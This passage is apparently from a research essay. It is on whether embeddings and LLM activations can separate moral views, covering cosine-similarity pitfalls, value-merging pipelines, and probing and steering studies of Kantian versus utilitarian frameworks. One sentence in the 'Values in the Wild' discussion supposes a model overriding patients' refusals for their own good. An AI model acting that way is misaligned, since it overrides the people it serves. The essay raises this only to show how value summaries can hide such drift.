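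Work on arguments has repeatedly found that embeddings have trouble separating opposing views. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies distinguishing arguments for and against the same claim as the main difficulty in argument search. *ArguAgent* (2026) describes a classroom tool that groups students by their views. Clustering embeddings, the first method tried, could not separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape", and a language model that read the answers did better. The information can be present in a model even when cosine similarity misses it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that models represent synonymy and antonymy in particular internal activations, but that the similarity of the final embeddings does not reflect these relations.

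### Alike in what respect?

Two texts can reach the same verdict on different grounds, and a single similarity score for the pair can't show both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, illustrate the general problem with dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are to people. Most of us, if asked how similar the two animals are, would want to know in what respect. Peterson's critics wanted to know the same thing about moral cases.

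Grand and colleagues recovered the separate respects by projecting word vectors onto a direction for each feature. For size, the direction ran from words such as "small" to words such as "big". They ran 52 experiments, each pairing a category with a feature, and compared the results with ratings from about 25 people per experiment. The median correlation was 0.47. It reached 0.94 for the gender of first names and fell to −0.15 for the cost of living in cities. The raters mostly agreed with one another even where the method failed, so disagreement among them does not explain the failures.

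The choice of end points also matters. The median correlation dropped to 0.06 with only one end of the scale, such as "big" without "small". Diachek, Brown-Schmidt and Polyn (2023), in *Items Outperform Adjectives in a Computational Model of Binary Semantic Classification*, got better results by replacing the adjectives with averages of the vectors for things that everyone had judged big and things that everyone had judged small. By analogy, a direction for "respect for persons" might work best if researchers built it from clear examples of respect and disrespect, but a Kantian and a utilitarian might choose different examples.

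*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses a statistical procedure to find axes that people can interpret, then treats cosine similarity as the sum of similarities along those axes. For example, the invented sentences K and U forbid deceiving a friend on Kantian and utilitarian grounds. Their cosine of 0.88 is the sum of 0.94 from the topic and −0.06 from the ground. The negative term reflects the disagreement, but the topic's contribution is about sixteen times as large.

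### The same model, different cosines

A cosine also depends on how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommendation models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These models predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of two embeddings. If a user is at (1, 1) and two films are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine of the two films is 0.6. Multiplying the user's first number by 4 and dividing each film's first number by 4 moves the user to (4, 1) and the films to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The predictions stay the same, but the films' cosine changes to −0.6.

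Under one common training objective, the two versions score equally well, so the films' similarity depends on arbitrary details of the training run. Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that left every prediction unchanged but made the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. A second common objective does determine the cosines uniquely, but the paper leaves open whether those values are useful. Steck and colleagues prove the problem only for linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks.

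Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from comparing angles in a model whose training ignored them. Training that keeps every embedding at length 1 rules out a rescaling like the one above, because it would change the lengths. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special arrangements in which rescaling preserves the lengths. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can be rescaled to (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which also have length 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to −0.5. Such exceptions should be very rare in a space with thousands of texts, and the reply seems right for HiVES, whose training kept every embedding at length 1.

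Even so, a cosine can be fixed by training and still measure meaning poorly. Bouhsine says the cosines of sentence-transformers, a family of encoders that normalise during training, reflect genuine semantic relationships, but the encoder that put "hoax" closer than "no doubt" belongs to that family.

The range of cosine scores also varies between models. For pairs that people rated as almost unrelated, most of the models in Cao's study gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore strong evidence of a shared topic in some models and almost no evidence in others. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether an encoder's geometry makes cosine reliable. Word frequency also affects the scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as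 a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines from the early model BERT understate the similarity of common words. If newer encoders share this flaw, it would affect "good" and "wrong" more than "non-maleficence". Any report that two values have a cosine of 0.8 should therefore name the encoder and give the typical cosine for unrelated texts.

### Treat like cases alike

These faults matter more in moral cases, because a small change in wording can change the verdict. "The surgeon removed her kidney with her consent" describes a donation, but replacing "with" with "without" makes it describe a mutilation. Almost any ethical theory would reverse its verdict, while an encoder that attends mainly to shared words would give the two sentences nearly the same embedding.

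An ethical framework may also treat two cases as the same when their descriptions share almost no vocabulary. Suppose a borrower promises to repay money that he has no intention of repaying, and a charity sends its donors a photograph of a well it never dug. A Kantian may well treat these as the same case, because the borrower and the charity each obtain money through a deception to which the victim could not possibly agree. A utilitarian might separate them if the charity had spent the donations on vaccines that saved hundreds of lives.

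A better encoder can't remove the difficulty with this second pair. The Kantian needs the borrower and the charity to be close together, while the utilitarian may need them to be far apart. If so, any single cut-off will give the wrong answer for at least one of the two theories, because the space contains only one cosine for the pair. Researchers could give each theory its own direction or its own weights for the dimensions, and so its own distances. But those distances would only reflect what each theory already counts as close.

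Kantians and utilitarians both accept the rule that we should treat like cases alike, which was Peterson's starting point, but the rule applies only after someone has decided which differences are relevant. Two drivers who speed past the same school at the same time of day should get the same fine, even if one car is red. If one driver was rushing a child to hospital, people will start to disagree about whether the cases are still alike, and the rule doesn't settle that disagreement. Using cosine similarity to settle it means treating cases as alike when people write about them in similar ways, a standard I doubt any moral philosopher holds.

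Even if an embedding model could learn from thousands of human verdicts which differences between cases are relevant, much as a judge learns this from precedents, a utilitarian who thinks those verdicts give too much weight to promises would have no reason to defer to them. Whether or not the model has learned this, closeness can help identify pairs of cases to ask someone about. If a person has given opposite verdicts on two cases that lie close together, either some relevant difference explains the verdicts or the person has been inconsistent.

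### How two projects merge values

Researchers already rely on closeness in the embedding space when they collect values from many people or conversations. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses it for collective decisions, including an audit that used the cosine between questions to measure how well a set of questions served each participant. Two larger projects show what happens when someone has to decide whether two values are the same.

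Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. In their process, Moral Graph Elicitation, GPT-4 interviews each participant and writes a "values card", which lists what that person pays attention to when making such a choice. The cards are more specific than ordinary value words such as "honesty", which can become one card about matching claims to the evidence, another about preventing misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

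An embedding model finds the cards in the existing pool that are nearest to each new card, using only the lists of what people attend to. A language model then applies four criteria. Someone following either card must attend to exactly the same things, the writer of one must feel that the other fully captures what they care about, the cards must be about equally detailed, and both writers would have to see any remaining difference as an oversight. If a card passes, the participant sees it and says how well it fits. The study ended with 85 distinct values, and 95 percent of participants felt that their merged card represented them well.

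These safeguards are serious, and the embedding only proposes candidates. But the pool starts empty, so the order in which people arrive can matter. Suppose the language model accepts matches between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. If B arrives first, A and C both merge into it, and nobody compares them. If A arrives first, B merges into A and C stays separate. The criteria also cover only what people attend to, not what they would conclude. Two people may attend to the same features of a pregnancy but weigh them so differently that they give opposite advice.

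A wrong merge would affect the next stage, where participants vote on which of two values is wiser in a given context. Votes for one view would count for the other, and a developer might train a model on the result. If the card about misunderstandings were merged into the one about evidence, a chatbot could qualify its claims carefully and never check whether the user had understood them. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging values for a similar reason, since averaging loses information about which value suits which context.

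In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead set out to summarise the values that the company's Claude models express. They used Claude to extract short labels such as "patient wellbeing" from 308,210 conversations, and obtained 3,307 distinct values. They embedded the labels with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder from the global warming example, and used k-means to group nearby labels. A smaller Claude model wrote and refined descriptions of broader categories, and the procedure assigned each value to the category that fitted best. Repeating these steps produced 266 categories, then 26, then 5.

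The encoder's trouble with negation probably matters less here, because labels of one to four words rarely contain "not". Huang and colleagues reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear or inaccurate. They don't report asking anyone whether the values inside a cluster belonged together. Their main human check tested how accurately labels were extracted. Six annotators reviewed 80 conversations and judged the extracted values correct in 98.8 percent of cases. The researchers did not measure how much the annotators agreed.

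The published data includes the original labels, so a reader can undo a bad grouping. This is harder once one person's card has replaced another's. The summaries could still mislead. If "patient autonomy" and "patient wellbeing" shared a cluster, and a new model began to override patients' refusals for their own good, the cluster's total might not change.

### A test before merging

A better test would put three questions to people who hold the theory in question:

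1. Does the theory give both items the same verdict?
2. Does it give that verdict on the same ground?
3. Does it give both the same answer in a case built to divide them?

One can build a dividing case by finding something that only one of the two items mentions and inventing a situation in which it decides what to do. For "patient autonomy" and "patient wellbeing", the case could be a competent adult who refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Autonomy supports respecting the refusal and wellbeing supports the transfusion, so the two items should stay separate, even though they recommend the same thing in most consultations. K and U fail on the second question, and for a strict Kantian, a lie that would save the friend's life confirms this. For the borrower and the charity, a Kantian might answer yes to all three questions, while a utilitarian might stop at the vaccines. Merging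 them would then be sound in a Kantian's catalogue but a mistake in one that both of them use.

One dividing case is enough to block a merge, but failing to find one proves little unless someone has searched hard. Merging items because no dividing case is known also brings back the problem of chains, since it's possible that nobody has looked for a case that divides A from C. Testers can avoid this by using the same set of cases for every item in a proposed cluster. If A and B match on all of them, and B and C do too, then A and C must match.

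The 3,307 values in Huang and colleagues' study make about 5.5 million pairs, which is too many to test, so it makes sense to shortlist pairs with an embedding model. The testers should also include a random sample of distant pairs, because the shortlist would miss equivalent items that are worded very differently. When a pair fails the test, they can link the two items instead of merging them, and label the link with what the items share and how they differ.

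## Testing whether rival frameworks stay distinct inside language models

The test for merging relies on people who hold the theory in question. A language model's activations might offer quicker evidence. If Kantian and utilitarian reasons produce different activation patterns, researchers could build a value space that keeps the theories apart. Otherwise, the space will lose the distinction no matter where its builders set the cut-off. Several groups looked for such differences in 2026. Some found separate directions for different moral outlooks, while others found the directions interchangeable. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments varied different things.

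### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run labelled texts through the model, record the activation **h** for each text at one layer, and fit a list of weights **w** and a number b so that

P = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction, since moving **h** along **w** raises P. If a probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the property or something that goes along with it. The model might still make no use of that information when it answers.

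Steering tests whether a direction affects the answers. Researchers take a direction **v**, often the average activation for one set of texts minus the average for another, and add it to the activations while the model writes:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets how much of **v** is added. If the answers change, the vector has a causal effect on them. Its name may still be misleading, since **v** contains every average difference between the two sets of texts.

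### Five kinds of moral question

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used the ETHICS benchmark, a set of moral questions in five categories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They trained each probe to predict the right answers in one category, then tested it on the other four. If a model represents morality on a single scale from bad to good, each probe should work in all five categories.

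In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on the same category they were trained on had accuracies from about 84 percent for utilitarianism to 95 percent for virtue. Accuracy was lower and uneven when they were tested on other categories. The deontology probe was right on 67 percent of virtue questions, while the commonsense probe was right on 51 percent of justice questions, close to chance. The probes' confidence stayed very high even where they failed. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model represents the frameworks in partly separate ways, with some shared features.

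A probe trained on one category may fail on another simply because the tasks differ. Virtue items test whether a behaviour shows a certain trait, while deontology items present an excuse for not doing something. Utilitarianism items present two scenarios, A and B, and the label records which is more pleasant. A probe that has learned to detect whether the more pleasant scenario is A can't be expected to work on excuses, even if the model has only one moral scale.

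After submitting the paper, the researchers ran further checks, which support this explanation. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly. Steering models along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or answer B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The researchers now say the probes partly detect surface features of the benchmark's templates.

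When the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers varied more from one attempt to the next, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. This might reflect a conflict between the two theories within the model. Hard questions might also make both the probes and the model less reliable, and Xu and colleagues have not yet controlled for difficulty.

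### Separate directions for moral foundations

Using one format for every category removes the most obvious of these problems. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and a similar number that break only a social convention. In each of 14 models, they used differences between average activations to get a vector for each foundation. They then projected Reddit posts onto these vectors to test whether, for example, posts that people had labelled "care" lay further along the care vector than non-moral posts.

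Posts labelled with a moral foundation scored higher on average than non-moral posts, for all five foundations in all seven models trained only to predict text. The average gap was 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group, so the groups overlap a great deal. Even in the model with the clearest separation, a labelled post outscored a non-moral one only about two times in three. Yu and colleagues had also picked the layer with the widest gap for each foundation.

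In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering with a foundation's vector also raised or lowered the model's score for that foundation on a standard questionnaire, almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. This is good evidence that the vectors causally affect the answers, but weaker evidence that the care vector represents care specifically, since a vector for "take morality seriously" would also raise the care score.

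Some foundations were more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model, with a gap between 0.06 and 0.27, whereas sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart in one Llama model. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, although Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on text, followed by training for compliance, pushed fairness, loyalty and authority together. They do not treat the result as a test of whether the theory describes human morality.

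Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between such directions more directly, for six foundations in three small models. Each moral sentence had a neutral partner of similar length, structure and topic. Cosines near 1 would mean that the models detected only "something moral", and cosines near 0 that the foundations had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that went through the same procedure. The foundations therefore share something, but most of each direction is its own. (With only 32 training pairs per foundation, noise may have made the directions look further apart than they are.)

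The paper also calls the foundations "frameworks", though Reblitz-Richardson explains in a footnote that the word does not refer to theories such as deontology or utilitarianism. The foundations differ in subject matter. A sentence about care tends to mention suffering, and one about loyalty tends to mention a group or a betrayal. But Kant and Mill can disagree about the same case, such as whether to lie to a pursuer to protect a friend. A model that separates care from loyalty therefore need not separate Kant's theory from Mill's.

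### Distinct directions with the same effect

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments suggested that each system has its own direction in a model's activations, but that all the directions lie in a small shared subspace, rather than in separate regions or along a single axis of endorsement. When the researchers intervened with one system's direction in place of another's, it could produce the other's effect, though how well it did so depended on the target.

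Two vectors can be geometrically distinct but have the same causal effect on a model's answers. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so they are about 74 degrees apart and a probe could easily distinguish them. But if the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate of its activations, adding either vector raises that coordinate by 0.8 and produces the same answer.

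Studies that measure only geometry, such as Reblitz-Richardson's study of angles, therefore can't show that rival directions do different things. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) make a related point about single neurons in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. About 5 percent of the neurons their tool listed for moral prompts had descriptions related to ethics, but they warn that a small share or a high rank doesn't show how much those neurons contribute to the answer.

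The shared subspace was already present in models that had only learned to predict text. Fine-tuning on example answers reshaped it more than the later preference training did. So the overlap between theories is probably not just a side effect of training chatbots to be agreeable.

### Rules, consequences and verdicts

If the shared subspace is about endorsement, an experiment on the grounds for moral judgments needs to separate those grounds from the verdicts. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) did this with a two-by-two design. Half the questions cited a rule ("Given the social rule that ..., is this action acceptable?") and half asked about outcomes. Within each half, the correct answers were split evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Framing and verdict were therefore uncorrelated, so a probe for one could not gain accuracy by detecting the other.

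Shi found two directions at right angles in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Positions along the first had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the framing, and positions along the second had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the verdict. Each had almost no correlation with the other variable. This rules out a single scale of strictness with rule-based questions at the severe end.

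However, the framing was easy to identify because all questions of the same type used much the same words. Shi wrote 32 new items with different wording and compared the probe with simpler classifiers that use only the text. The table shows the share of questions whose framing each method identified.

| Classifier | Benchmark phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| List of cue words chosen by hand | 0.879 | 0.750 |
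| Statistics of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Statistics of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |

The probe's score of 0.594 means it got 19 out of 32 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The probe beat the two classifiers trained on word statistics, but a hand-written list of cue words got 24 right. On one section of the benchmark where both framings began with the same words, a probe trained on the other sections scored 0.517, so the original probe seems to have learned mostly the wording.

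Steering along the framing direction changed verdicts about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions. For each of ten scenarios, Shi wrote a rule question and an outcome question with opposite right answers. Steering corrected three of the ten answers to rule questions and changed none of the answers to outcome questions. Shi takes this as a sign that the direction does more than make the model say "acceptable", but ten scenarios is a small sample. When a prompt contained neither framing, its position along the direction did not predict whether the model would reason from rules or from consequences (correlation −0.06).

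Shi does not call the framings deontological and utilitarian, because those theories include commitments that the questions do not cover, such as Kant's demand that a principle be universal or the utilitarian practice of adding up welfare across people. A model whose activations separate the two framings has, in Shi's words, "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory." This seems right, since a utilitarian such as Mill could answer a question that cites a rule, and would do so by considering the consequences of following it.

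### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun asked models to apply the theories by name and used each theory as a check on the other. Steering studies usually compare a vector with no vector or with a random one. Those comparisons can show that a "Kantian vector" changes the answers, but not that it makes them more Kantian than utilitarian. The competing-target test compares the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector that researchers have built the same way.

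Xu and Sun experimented on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Using 64 moral situations, they turned the differences in activations between framework and neutral requests into vectors. They did this by three methods, one of them a probe, and all three gave nearly the same direction. They then steered the models on situations they had not used to build the vectors.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard the response used, how the response applied that standard to the situation, and how well this supported the conclusion. A response earned no points for merely mentioning Kant. Dividing the total by 6 gives a score from 0 to 1.

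Write Y_K for the Kantian score and Y_U for the utilitarian one, and put the vector used in brackets. The specificity of each vector is

Spec(K) = Y_K(**v**_K) − Y_K(**v**_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(**v**_U) − Y_U(**v**_K)

and the test reports the average of the two. Suppose that either vector raises the Kantian score from 0.4 to 0.6 and the utilitarian score from 0.3 to 0.5. Each vector appears to succeed when we compare it with no steering, since its own framework gains 0.2. Yet both specificities are 0, because the rival vector did just as well.

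An experiment too small to detect a difference would prove little by failing to find one, so Xu and Sun fixed in advance the smallest specificity that would be useful. They chose 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on one of the three criteria. They counted a pair of vectors as below this margin only if the upper end of a 95 percent confidence bound on its specificity was below it. They also ran the same comparison with written instructions to confirm that the models and the scoring could separate the theories. They measured each instruction's selectivity, which is how much more it raises its own framework's score than the rival's.

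The results below are for average-difference vectors at the higher of two doses, over 32 situations.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of written instructions | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Specificity of vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound on specificity | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pairs of identical responses | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The instructions separated the theories almost as sharply as the scale allows, but the vectors didn't to any useful degree. In some cases the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical responses, which no scorer could tell apart.

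In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy, wrote about fairness and the school's reputation, and scored 0.83 for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. When instructed to apply Kantian ethics, it wrote about universal laws and not treating the student as a means, and scored 1 for Kantian ethics and 0 for utilitarianism. With either steering vector, it still wrote about fairness and the school's reputation, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

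The doses may have been too small. The higher dose was only a sixth to a half as long as the shift that an instruction produces, and many of Qwen's identical responses also matched its unsteered one. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the comparison with vectors at the full length of that shift and at twice the length. Most pairs still failed to reach the margin. Some of the larger edits in OLMo reached it, at 0.12 to 0.16, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector just lowered it further. At another layer, one pair in Llama reached 0.09.

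It may also be that no vector could have passed the test. To check, Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice their natural length, these vectors moved responses toward their own tones, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. The method can therefore produce vectors that have their intended effect, though it did not do so for the two ethical theories.

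### What a cosine of 0.875 leaves over

The average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. Take the midpoint, 0.875, and give both vectors a length of 1. Each one is the sum of a shared part **s** and a specific part, which is **d** for one theory and −**d** for the other:

**s** = (**v**_K + **v**_U) / 2

**d** = (**v**_K − **v**_U) / 2

Adding these gives **v**_K = **s** + **d**, and subtracting them gives **v**_U = **s** − **d**. With c for the cosine, the squared length of the specific part is

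|**d**|² = (|**v**_K|² + |**v**_U|² − 2 **v**_K · **v**_U) / 4 = (1 + 1 − 2c) / 4 = (1 − c) / 2

By the same steps, |**s**|² = (1 + c) / 2. The two parts are at right angles, because **s** · **d** = (|**v**_K|² − |**v**_U|²) / 4 = 0, so their squared lengths add up to 1.

When the cosine c between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors is 0.875, the part they share makes up 93.75 percent of each vector's squared length. The specific part, which contains everything that separates them, makes up the other 6.25 percent. In two dimensions, the vectors would be about (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). The tone vectors had cosines between 0.2 and 0.5, so their specific part made up 25 to 40 percent.

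The length of **d** is the square root of 0.0625, or 0.25, and this limits what the vectors can do. Suppose that a small edit **v** changes the Kantian score minus the utilitarian score by α(**g** · **v**), where **g** is a fixed vector that says how sensitive the answers are to each direction. The average specificity is then

α(**g** · **v**_K − **g** · **v**_U) / 2 = α(**g** · **d**)

The shared part has cancelled out. Since **d** is a quarter as long as the full vector, the pair can have only a quarter of the effect of a full-length edit along **d**. This holds for small edits, but large ones may behave differently.

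The cosine of 0.875 compares two changes in the activations, each measured from a neutral request. Its value depends on that starting point, so it doesn't show that Kantian ethics and utilitarianism are mostly alike. If we measure from the average of the two vectors instead, we subtract **s** from both and get **d** and −**d**, whose cosine is −1. That isn't evidence of conflict either, because any two different vectors would give −1 after this subtraction. The dependence on the starting point also makes 0.875 hard to compare with Reblitz-Richardson's 0.26, which came from moral sentences and their neutral partners.

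### A request to apply some framework

Xu and Sun's measurements suggest that most of the "Kantian vector" represents a request to apply some framework, perhaps not even a moral one, rather than moral content that the two theories have in common. They recorded the shift in a model when it is asked to apply an ethical framework without being told which. The part that the two theories' vectors share was closer to this shift than to the one produced by an equally long paragraph with no moral content. The vectors for Aristotelian virtue ethics and two social contract theories had the same large component. Requests for an economic or a legal perspective also shared a component, which had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one.

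Adding the shared component alone also moved responses toward the Kantian side, by a seventh to a third as much as an instruction did. But random vectors of the same length had a similar effect, about a tenth as large as an instruction's, because large disturbances lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared component clearly had a larger effect than random vectors only in OLMo.

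Steering along **d** alone, without the shared part, recovered about a tenth of the selectivity of written instructions when **d** was kept at its natural length, no more than a random vector did. Lengthening the vector recovered a quarter to four-tenths before the responses lost too much coherence or accuracy, compared with an eighth at most for random vectors. This direction therefore contains some information about which theory to apply, but not enough to replace the instruction.

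The models follow written instructions so well that they must get the rest from somewhere. Xu and Sun replaced the activations of a neutral prompt's last token, at every layer, with those the token would have had after a framework instruction. This recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. Apparently, the models keep drawing on the words of the instruction while they write, and no single position contains a summary of them. An embedding, however, has to summarize a text in one list of numbers. Embedding models are specially trained to do this, so they may lose less, but a builder would have to test that.

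This explains how a model can write a clearly Kantian answer on request even though vectors named for rival frameworks have the same effect. It also explains the earlier experiments. Probes and angle measurements can detect the small part of a vector that is specific to one framework, because a classifier needs only a slight but consistent difference, while steering adds the whole vector, most of which the frameworks share.

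### Steering by the name of a theory

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much better control in *Where Paths Split*. They look for layers where the same attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) matter for both utilitarianism and deontology but feed different units in the next step. They cut the connection to the units for the unwanted theory. They also extract one direction for each theory and try to keep what the two share from dominating. The user then sets weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3, and the method makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the two directions this balance. On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters followed the chosen weights reliably and kept most of their general abilities.

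The main measures, however, track which theory the model names. One counts a response as utilitarian if it contains "utilitarian" or "utilitarianism" and none of the deontological terms. The other compares how likely the model is to continue "From a" with the first token of each theory's name. Under the first measure, a response that names utilitarianism but then argues about duties would still count as utilitarian. Xu and Sun's scoring gives no credit for naming a theory, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

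Yuan and colleagues also report a human evaluation that supports their method. Xu and Sun tested a simpler direction between the theories instead of that method, in other models and mostly at a single layer. Edits at several well-chosen places may still change the reasoning as well as the label. One could test this by scoring Yuan and colleagues' steered responses for both theories with the theories' names removed.

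### Small models, templates and automated scoring

The competing-target test covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The workshop paper found interchangeable directions in models of up to 72 billion, so the effect is probably not confined to the smallest models. In larger models, more of the activations could still encode what separates the theories. Xu and Sun's tests of the theories were also in English only and covered one pair of rivals.

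Benchmarks are a more serious weakness, because a question's template can reveal its category. The ETHICS questions misled the probes in March, and Yuan and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose their attention heads. Shi's questions came from three benchmarks and still had recognisable wording. Language models wrote many of the scenarios for the two studies of moral foundations. People reviewed Yu and colleagues' scenarios, but a reviewer can confirm that a scenario is about loyalty without noticing that most of the loyalty scenarios in the set are unusually cheerful.

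Xu and Sun's scores come from language models, with no independent human judgments. A second scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on which vectors were below the margin. But its Kantian scores correlated with the first scorer's at only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores. Two careful readers of Kant might disagree as much, but the low agreement makes small differences in the Kantian score less reliable than large contrasts, such as the one between instructions and vectors.

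The scores also measure the reasons a response gives, not the verdict it reaches when the theories conflict. No one checked whether a Kantian vector would make a model tell the truth to a pursuer who comes to the door looking for his victim, while a utilitarian vector would make it lie. Testing such cases would be useful because two vectors might produce similar prose but still lead the model to different verdicts in close cases.

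Researchers can run the same test without steering to check a claim that a value space has a Kantian direction. They would build a utilitarian direction from the same situations by the same method, then use each direction to rank new texts by how Kantian the reasoning is. If the utilitarian direction ranks them about as well, the supposedly Kantian direction represents moral theorising in general.

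## Using the space to separate verbal disputes from real ones

A value space that can't be used to distinguish Kantian from utilitarian reasoning may still help identify misunderstandings over words. Two people can argue because each means something different by "fair", or overlook that they agree because one talks about desert and the other about merit. A value space could help identify both mistakes by comparing what people say under a label instead of the labels themselves. The best evidence for this use comes from psychology, where researchers have tried it on thousands of questionnaire items and checked the results against people's answers.

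### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists use questionnaires to infer traits and attitudes, which they call constructs. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they share a label, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different constructs because their labels differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives an example of each. "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" both appear under the label "orderliness", although the first may have more to do with spontaneity. "I finish whatever I begin" appears under both "grit" and "conscientiousness".

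Nobody could sort out the whole field by reading. The American Psychological Association's database of tests contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, and 43,000 measures make over 900 million pairs. Wulff and Mata describe the problem as "taxonomic incommensurability", meaning that research traditions connect their terms to observations in incompatible ways. (This is a problem of classification, unlike the incommensurability of values that have no common unit.)

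Wulff and Mata used embeddings to find inconsistently labeled psychological scales in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). *Item Embeddings Clarify the Structure of Personality* describes an earlier stage of their work, with data from 459 personality measures containing more than 4,000 items. For the 2025 study, they retrained a language model on 200,000 pairs of items, using the correlation between people's answers to the two items in each pair. They then embedded items, scales (sets of items that researchers score together) and construct labels in one space. Two scales with the same label but distant embeddings suggest a jingle fallacy, and two close scales with different labels suggest a jangle fallacy. By reassigning labels to the scales they fitted best, Wulff and Mata proposed a version of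 the field with 75 percent fewer constructs.

That figure shows how much overlap the method can find, but some of the merged constructs may be worth keeping apart. Wulff and Mata give the example of feeling stressed and having raised levels of the hormone cortisol, which are related in meaning but may be distinct in theory. *Beyond redundancy* warns that researchers who worry mainly about jangle tend to mistake real diversity for duplication, so it asks for more attention to jingle, where a shared word hides a difference.

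Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* that Wulff and Mata ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative. This makes sense for grouping personality items, since "I am talkative" and "I keep quiet" both concern extraversion. The same shortcut would be dangerous in ethics, because a moral space built this way would place "lying is always wrong" close to "lying is often fine".

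### Predicting answers before anyone gives them

In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) kept the signs of the correlations and ran a preregistered test of their model, SurveyBot3000. It is a retrained version of all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that placed "Global warming is a hoax" so close to its opposite. The original encoder made the same kind of mistake with personality items, giving "I am the life of the party" a cosine of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". Hommel and Arslan first trained it to give contradictory sentences negative cosines, then trained it on correlations between people's answers to survey items.

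For the test, they chose 246 items from a wide range of scales, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and recorded the model's predictions for all 30,135 pairs before collecting answers. They recruited 470 Americans and kept 387 after removing careless respondents. The predicted correlations between items correlated at 0.59 with the real ones, after an adjustment for sampling error. The figure was 0.84 both for correlations between whole scales and for the scales' reliability (how consistently a scale's items go together). The original encoder reached only 0.33 for items and about 0.50 for scales.

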